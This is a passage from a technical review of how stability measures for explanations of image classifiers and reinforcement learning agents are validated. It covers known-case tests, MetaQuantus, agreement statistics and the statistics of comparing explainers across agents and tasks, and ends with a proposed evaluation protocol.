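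For the good case, they trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles on textured backgrounds. The tree predicted a number computed from the count of each shape. Each prediction follows a path of tests on single pixels, so the path shows exactly which pixels the tree used. They scored each pixel on the path by how much its test reduced Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at that point in the tree. Since this explanation comes directly from the model, they expected a sensitivity of 0.

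The bad case uses no model. For each image, every attribution score was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the "prediction" from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The sensitivity was expected to be 1.

| Case | Expected | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random scores | 1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

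Random noise scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say this happened because the measures count only neighbours with similar predictions. This explanation doesn't fit their own formulas, which select neighbours by distance in the input. Dropping some neighbours also wouldn't bring the attributions for the remaining ones closer together.

The formulas as printed can't produce these numbers if each neighbour gets fresh random scores. Even with a single pixel, two independent draws differ by 1.13 on average, and more pixels only increase the distance. A likelier cause is that the software divided by the length of the image, as some versions of max-sensitivity do. Two random maps with $D$ pixels are about $\sqrt{2D}$ apart, and an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is $r$ has length $r\sqrt D$, so the score would be

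$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{r\sqrt D} = \frac{\sqrt 2}{r}$$

With pixel values from 0 to 255, a typical $r$ of 135 gives 0.0105, almost exactly the published result. If this guess about the pixel range is right, the measures failed because of the units. The same division would push the decision tree's score towards 0.000, whether or not its explanations changed.

The expected scores are questionable too. Neither measure has an upper limit of 1, so 1 isn't the correct score for noise. And a correct explanation needn't be perfectly stable, because slightly changing a pixel so that it crosses one of the tree's thresholds changes the path through the tree and therefore the explanation.

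In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025) ran the same two tests on more measures and reported that only the local Lipschitz estimate passed both. They give no scores and don't name the other measures. Division could explain this result too, because the Lipschitz estimate divides by the length of the nudge, which is much smaller than the length of the image.

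They then used the estimate to approve explanations of a chest X-ray classifier, treating 0 as the best score, 1 as the worst and anything up to 0.1 as acceptable. The mean score was 0.082, with a standard deviation of 0.108. But the Lipschitz estimate can also exceed 1, so the cut-off is arbitrary. With a standard deviation that large, some images must have scored above 0.1.

### MetaQuantus: small and large disturbances

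*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework that doesn't need known scores. It disturbs the input or the network's weights and checks how the measure's scores change. The scores should stay similar after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, and become clearly worse after a disruptive one, which changes the class.

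For images, a minor disturbance might add noise of up to 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive one noise of up to 1. Weights get multiplied by random numbers centred on 1, with a small or large spread. The overall score averages four parts:

$$\mathrm{MC} = \tfrac14\Big[\bar p_{\text{minor}} + (1-\bar p_{\text{disruptive}}) + r_{\text{minor}} + w_{\text{disruptive}}\Big]$$

- $\bar p$ is the average p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the measure's scores before and after the disturbance. A high p-value means that the test found no systematic change.
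- $r_{\text{minor}}$ is the share of explainers' ranks that stay the same after a minor disturbance.
- $w_{\text{disruptive}}$ is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive disturbance.

The framework's maximum score is 1. Hedström and colleagues checked the framework on two useless measures. One always returned the same scores, so it gets $(1+0+1+0)/4 = 0.5$. The other returned random numbers, and the parts of its score average about 0.31.

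The main experiment used 206 ImageNet photos, a standard image network and three explainers. The table gives the results for the two stability measures, averaged over the input and weight tests.

| Part | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar scores after minor disturbance | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Different scores after disruption | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Same ranks after minor disturbance | 0.93 | 0.91 |
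| Worse scores after disruption | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Overall | 0.610 | 0.615 |

The overall scores are practically equal, given standard deviations of about 0.07, and not far above the 0.5 that a measure would get if it never changed its answer. But even a good measure can't be expected to score much above 0.88 if it relies on random sampling, because its p-values average about 0.5 when a minor disturbance has no systematic effect.

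Under both measures, the explainers stayed in nearly the same order after a minor disturbance, which is useful for a ranking, but the measures did worse on disruption. In one of the two tests, max-sensitivity changed every time but got worse in only 2% of cases. This result isn't necessarily a fault, because attributions don't have to become less stable when the input or network is disrupted. A linear function's gradient, for example, should have a sensitivity of 0 before and after. Hedström and colleagues also divide max-sensitivity by the length of the input, so noise that lengthens the input lowers the score.

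Averaged over four image datasets, stability measures and randomisation tests did better than measures of fidelity, localisation and complexity. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable measure may not be valid, because it can consistently measure the wrong thing. They leave regression to future work because it is unclear how large a change in a real-valued output counts as disruptive. Anyone using MetaQuantus on action-values or continuous thrust would have to settle this first.

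### Do inputs and measures agree on the ranking?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used statistics from psychological testing to evaluate measures of fidelity. The same statistics also apply to measures of stability.

They treated each image as a judge that ranks the explainers. Krippendorff's alpha then measures how well the judges agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

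$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues used one network, trained on the small photos of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and 10,000 test images. They compared four explainers and an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the network. They scored each method by how far the network's output fell as they removed pixels from most to least relevant, how far it fell in the reverse order, and how well a pixel's attribution correlated with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

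The highest alpha, 0.48, came from removing the most relevant pixels first and replacing them with the dataset's average colour. Even then, disagreement between images was about half of what chance would produce. Alpha fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, because the edge detector had ranked consistently low across images. Filling with random colours lowered it further, to 0.13. An explainer with the best average score could therefore easily be the wrong choice for the next image.

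Measures of the same property also disagreed. For each explainer, Tomsett and colleagues correlated pairs of measures over the images. The single-pixel measure correlated with removal of the most relevant pixels at only 0.00 to 0.34. Two versions of the removal test that differed only in the fill, which Huber and colleagues' insertion test also varied, correlated at 0.57 to 0.77. Scores from removing the most relevant pixels first and the least relevant first correlated positively, at 0.11 to 0.77, even though a high score is good in one test and bad in the other. This is probably because some images lose their original class quickly whichever pixels are removed first. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best performers.

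*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted two of these reliability tests. Tomsett and colleagues didn't check whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, because their explainers and network were deterministic. This check is worth running on stability measures, because they usually draw random neighbours.

### A measure can pass one test and fail another

Each approach makes an assumption that can fail, and each would approve some useless measures.

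| Approach | Main assumption | Useless measure that could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known cases (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | A correct explanation is perfectly stable | One that detects pure noise and calls everything else perfect |
| Disturbance (Hedström and colleagues) | Disruption makes explanations worse | One that reports the network's uncertainty and ignores the explanation |
| Agreement (Tomsett and colleagues) | The best explainer is the same for most inputs | One that always ranks explainers alphabetically |

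In the published results, max-sensitivity failed on random explanations, yet it scored the same in MetaQuantus as the Lipschitz estimate, which reportedly passed. A measure that ranks methods alphabetically would get an alpha of 1 but couldn't react to disruption.

A good measure can also get a low alpha if the explainers' relative stability changes between states. For example, if one explainer is more stable while the lander hovers and another is more stable near touchdown, an accurate measure will rank them differently in those states. Failing a known case is the most informative of these results, provided the expected score is correct, because it shows directly what the measure got wrong. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues claim only that their tests can rule out a bad measure, since passing them doesn't prove that a measure is good.

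### Four cases on a lander

Hand-written lander policies let a tester work out the expected scores in advance. Suppose the inputs are on comparable scales and each measure uses 200 neighbours, all at a distance of 0.1 in random directions. The neighbours keep the leg flags at 0, since *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) warns against noise that creates inputs unlike the real data.

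1. A constant explainer returns the same eight scores for every state.
2. A random explainer draws eight new scores for every state, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. A linear policy fires the main engine when $-2v_y - y > 0$, where $y$ is height and $v_y$ is vertical velocity. The explained output is the left-hand side, and the explainers are the exact gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.
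4. A switching policy values the main engine at $-2v_y$ and doing nothing at $y$, and takes the higher. At $y=0.500$ and $v_y=-0.251$, it fires the engine by a margin of 0.002. The explainer is the exact gradient of an action's value.

| Case | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant explainer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random explainer | about 60 | about 6 | 3.9 |
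| Linear policy, gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear policy, Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Switching policy, main engine explained throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching policy, chosen action explained | 22 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The maxima for Integrated Gradients are exact, and sampling 200 random neighbours would give slightly lower values. Zero is the correct score for the constant explainer, which a fidelity test should reject.

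Integrated Gradients is exact for the linear policy but doesn't get a stability score of 0, because its attributions, $-y$ and $-2v_y$, change with the state. A validation test that required a perfect score for every correct explanation would wrongly fail all three measures here.

In the last row, the gradient with respect to height and velocity correctly jumps from $(0,-2)$ to $(1,0)$ when the chosen action changes. About half the neighbours are across the switch, so the average is half the maximum. If a study discards neighbours with a different action, all three scores fall to 0, and readers can tell that the agent was about to switch only from the number of discarded neighbours.

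The measures are likely to fail in different places:

- **Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity** depend on the size of the scores. If the random explainer's scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, its average sensitivity would be 0.04, better than the exact Integrated Gradients. Scaling every attribution to length 1 fixes this. The random explainer then averages 1.4 and the switching policy 0.7.
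- **The local Lipschitz estimate** has the same problem with scale. With every neighbour at the same distance, it is just max-sensitivity multiplied by 10, so agreement between the two is no evidence for either. With neighbours at varying distances, one just across the switch, at a distance of 0.002, would raise its score for the switching policy to about 1,100.
- **RIS** is undefined for the linear policy's gradient, because six of the eight scores are correctly zero. It can also approve noise. If a program nudges both leg flags by 0.05 and replaces their zeros with $10^{-6}$, the random explainer will usually score below 0.01.
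- **Spearman correlation** should average 0 for the random explainer, but with eight inputs about one comparison in twenty exceeds 0.64 by chance. It is undefined for a constant explainer that gives every input the same score.
- **The stability score of Ralinirina and colleagues** treats attributions as shares that add up to 1. It can't handle the linear policy's Integrated Gradients without some further step, because one score is negative and the other positive, and shares can't be negative.

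If the program resets the random explainer's seed before each explanation, every state gets the same scores. The random explainer then acts as a second constant explainer and no longer tests the worst case.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a stability score between 0 and 1, where 1 means no change, and works through the cases of a perfectly stable explainer and a random one. The fixed range makes it easier to state what score each should get. The attributions still need to be on a common scale first, because tiny random attributions change by tiny amounts and can look stable.

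Researchers should fix the settings on these cases before they see how any real explainer ranks. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that people can adjust evaluation settings until they get the result they want.

### No validation on trained agents

No published study appears to have validated a stability measure on reinforcement learning agents, although the literature is scattered enough that one may exist. The closest work is *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which presents a simulated games console with a fully known mechanism as a test object for explainers. Its discussion of earlier research describes saliency maps of agents as lacking validation. Knowing how the console works doesn't reveal how an agent's network uses the screen, so testing explanations of actions would still require hand-written policies.

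The gap matters most for RIS, the measure used for the rankings in XRL-Bench and in Portelli's trading study. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) lists it among the stability measures in use, but neither Miró-Nicolau and colleagues nor Hedström and colleagues tested it. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues may have tested it, and if they did, it failed. For VisionMask, Zuo and colleagues used the local Lipschitz estimate, which has somewhat better support, though only from tests on images.

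People have kept using measures after negative results. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of document-reading models, uses max-sensitivity and average sensitivity nearly two years after both failed on random noise.

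## Repeating a comparison across agents and tasks

Even a well-validated stability measure gives a score for only one explainer on one agent in one task. To generalize further, researchers need to test more agents and more tasks, and sampling many states can't replace either.

### What counts as an independent observation

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with two rats from a population whose average score is 50. Each rat is measured ten times, giving 20 data points. Treating these as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true average. Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves two observations and an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. That interval is too wide to be useful, but it reflects how little can be learned about a population from two rats. More measurements of the same rats would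 only improve the estimates for those two.

States within an episode are correlated, episodes share an agent, and agents share a task, so the right unit of independent observation depends on the claim. Episodes can serve as the unit for a claim about one deployed agent. The unit is the agent for a claim about all agents trained the same way on Lunar Lander, and the task for a claim about explainers in reinforcement learning generally.

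### A thousand states, five designs

Suppose a study compares two explainers by the difference in the logarithm of their RIS on the same state. This difference varies between tasks, between agents on one task, and between states for one agent. With $E$ tasks, $A$ agents per task and $S$ independent states per agent, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{E} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{EA} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{state}}}{EAS}$$

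The standard error is the square root of this sum. The table uses invented variances of 0.09 for tasks, 0.04 for agents and 0.25 for states. Every design has 1,000 states in total.

| Tasks | Agents per task | States per agent | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 1 | 40 | 0.07 |

In the first design, the standard error would still be 0.36 even with an unlimited number of states. A researcher who ran this design could not estimate that figure, because a single agent provides no estimate of the variance between agents or tasks. An error bar computed from the 1,000 states alone would be 0.016, about 23 times too small.

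The last design, with one agent per task, is the most precise and requires no more training runs than five tasks with five agents each. But nobody can tell whether an odd result comes from the task or the agent.

### Correlated states

The formula assumes independent states. If the correlation between two states falls by a constant factor $r$ with each step between them, a long run of $S$ consecutive states is worth about

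$$S_{\text{eff}} \approx S\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. With $r=0.95$, 1,000 consecutive states are worth about 26. This raises the standard error of the first design only from 0.36 to 0.37, because the task and the agent already dominate it. For a claim about that one agent it matters far more, since the standard error rises from 0.016 to 0.098. In the design with five tasks and five agents each, 40 consecutive states per agent are worth fewer than two independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.16. Taking one state from each of 40 episodes would avoid most of this loss.

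Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that doesn't assume any particular pattern of correlation. It was written for language-model tests in which several questions concern the same passage, but episodes can take the place of passages. If $d_{i,c}$ is the difference between two explainers on state $i$ of episode $c$, $\bar d$ is the average difference and $n$ is the number of states, then

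$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)}$$

On one reading-comprehension test, accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error of a model's score. The formula for clustered standard errors needs many clusters. With only one, the deviations sum to zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero.

### Statistics for a few training runs

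Researchers who compare training algorithms by return have had the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with the same algorithm, TRPO, changing only the seed, and split them into two groups of five. A t-test on the groups' learning curves, averaged over training, gave $t=-9.09$ and $p=0.0016$, as if the groups had used different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

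The choice of task can also reverse a ranking. In the same study, TRPO had the lowest average return of four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the highest on Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021; a different Agarwal from the one behind RIS) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They drew small subsets of these runs to see what a typical study would have concluded. They recommend reporting an interval from a stratified bootstrap, which draws runs at random with replacement within each game, recomputes the overall score, repeats this many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. This worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. For a simple average, this is because the bootstrap understates the standard error by a factor of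 $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$ with $N$ runs, which is 18% with three runs and 5% with ten.

More cautious intervals can require more runs to detect a difference between two algorithms. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the bootstrap needed 30 runs, while an interval with weaker assumptions needed as many as 1,000.

### Adapting these methods to explainers

Explainers have an advantage over training algorithms, because two of them can explain the same agent in the same state. Taking the difference on each state removes whatever makes that state hard for both. If both explainers' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

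Even with pairing, the difference between two explainers can vary across agents, with one explainer more stable on some agents and less stable on others. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations of experiments in which both treatments occur within every cluster, as two explainers do within every agent. When the analysis ignored variation in the treatment effect between clusters, the false positive rate could reach 20% to 50% instead of the intended 5%.

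A simple way to account for this is to average the paired differences within each agent, which gives one number per agent. A stratified bootstrap, which resamples those numbers within each task, then gives a confidence interval. It doesn't resample the tasks themselves, so the interval applies only to the tasks in the study. To make a claim about other tasks, researchers can average the agents' numbers within each task and compute an ordinary t-interval from the task averages.

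With five tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. At a standard error of 0.14, this is ±0.39 on the log scale, or a factor of about 1.5. One explainer's RIS would have to be about a third lower than the other's for the study to distinguish them. A sign test, which counts only the tasks on which each explainer has the lower RIS, can't reach significance at the 5% level with five tasks, because its two-sided p-value is 0.0625 even when the same explainer has the lower RIS on all five.

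Logarithms fail if an explainer's RIS is exactly zero, but ranks within each task still work. Another option from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. It prevents one extreme task from deciding the result, as Cart Pole did for the raw averages in XRL-Bench. But it can also hide a task on which an explainer fails badly, so the individual results should appear beside it.

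Comparing more than two explainers raises the chance of a false positive, because there are more pairs to test. Seven explainers make 21 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation with four equally good language models, in which uncorrected tests on the six pairs found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction) lowered this to 4%. On real data from six models, five of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

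Mandujano Reyes recommends a mixed model, a regression that estimates the variation at every level at once. His version gives each question and each subject its own difficulty but assumes that the gap between the two models being compared is the same in every subject. Researchers who use it to compare explainers should add terms that let the gap between explainers vary by agent and by task, or they risk the false positives that Aarts and colleagues found.

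### Attention trajectories across algorithms, rewards and tasks

Beylier and colleagues repeated one kind of attribution analysis on far more agents than most studies use. They tested whether conclusions about what agents attend to still held with other agents, tasks and attribution methods, but they didn't calculate a stability score or rank explainers. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, and they tracked each object's share of the attribution throughout training.

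The first part covers four Atari games and four training algorithms: A2C, PPO, deep Q-networks, and QR-DQN, a relative of deep Q-networks that predicts the whole distribution of returns. Each combination has ten agents, for 160 in all. In every game, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar attributions than agents trained with different ones. The permutation test shuffled the algorithm labels among the 40 agents for each game, so the unit of analysis was the agent. The p-value was 0.01 in all four games, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles.

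In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the attribution for deep Q-networks and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, scores collapsed for the first two algorithms and held up for the other two. Recolouring the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the four. For deep Q-networks, they found a probable cause in the size of the store of past experience from which the agents learn. Agents with a smaller store gave the bricks less attribution, and their scores held up better after the colour change. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

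The second part varies the reward in a custom Pong game with two balls. In one version the second ball earned nothing, and in the other it earned a point whenever the agent hit it. Across 50 agents per version, attribution was higher for the first ball when the second earned nothing, and higher for the second ball when hitting it earned a point. When 20 agents from each version could reach only one of the two balls, they usually went for the one with more attribution. The reward may not be the only cause, because the second ball also bounced off the opponent's paddle in one version and passed through it in the other.

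In the third part, PPO agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles. One task was to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. Attribution to the buttons was higher for agents trained with moving buttons ($p=0.009$, ten agents per group). The paper reports a paired test, but the effect size and p-value fit an unpaired one, which is the right choice for separately trained agents. The agents trained with moving buttons also performed much worse, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they relied on.

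Beylier and colleagues repeated the main analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blurring method.

| Finding | Repeated with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributions differ between training algorithms | All three, on Breakout and Space Invaders | Held |
| Deep Q-networks and QR-DQN favour the bricks | All three | Held, but SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share for A2C and PPO |
| The favoured ball depends on the version of Pong | All three | Held, with smaller differences |
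| Moving buttons receive more attribution | Gradient only | Same direction, but $p>0.01$ |

The comparisons between groups of agents mostly held when the attribution method changed, but the exact shares of attribution differed. In custom Pong, for example, the three alternative methods gave over 60% of the attribution to the background, far more than layer-wise relevance propagation did. Anyone claiming that an agent gives 60% of its attention to the bricks therefore needs to name the method used.

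The methods also didn't explain quite the same output. Layer-wise relevance propagation weighted the units of the last hidden layer by their relevance to the network's output, while the other three methods explained that layer directly, regardless of how its units contributed to the output. Some of the differences between methods may come from this choice. The finding about bricks is the best supported, because it held with all four methods and an intervention on the game confirmed it.

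### A protocol for comparing explainers

The following steps would let a study support a ranking of explainers beyond one agent.

1. Write down the claim, and choose the agents and tasks to match. A claim about new tasks needs several tasks, ideally more than five, because the number of tasks limits the precision.
2. Train several agents per task and report all of them. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that selecting which seeds to report can bias results. Save the trained networks too, since Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that rerunning the same 100 seeds gave scores with little correlation to the first set. Calculations on graphics processors aren't fully repeatable.
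3. Fix the explained output, such as the advantage of the action chosen in the original state, so that every explainer describes the same quantity.
4. Fix the neighbourhood. Every explainer should get the same states and the same neighbours, because a different neighbourhood can change the ranking by itself.
5. Include a constant explainer to check the fidelity test and a random one to check the stability measure. Run both on every task, since a measure's faults can depend on the task's inputs.
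6. Report how often the action changed between a state and its neighbours, and give the scores with and without those neighbours, so that readers can see how much of the instability comes from changes of action.
7. Pair stability with fidelity. Set the minimum fidelity in advance, such as beating random maps under at least two ways of filling hidden inputs, so that a stable but uninformative explainer can't win.
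8. Hold out some tasks. Choose the noise level, the number of samples and the fidelity threshold on the other tasks, then run the held-out ones once. An explainer can win on the tuning tasks merely because the settings happen to suit it there.
9. Report the ranking with its uncertainty. For each pair of explainers, give the average paired difference with an interval corrected for the number of pairs. For each explainer, give the share of bootstrap samples in which it came first, second and so on. If the data can't separate two explainers, call them tied.

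The last step often changes the conclusion. When Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues calculated such rank distributions for training algorithms on six control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were claimed to beat.

The protocol takes a lot of computation but doesn't need many states. Five tasks with five agents each, 40 states per agent and 200 neighbours per state require 201,000 explanations from every explainer. At ten seconds per explanation, roughly what LIME took on the basketball game in XRL-Bench, this takes 23 days on one machine. Using ten states per agent instead of 40 cuts this to six days, and with the variances assumed above, the standard error still rounds to 0.14.
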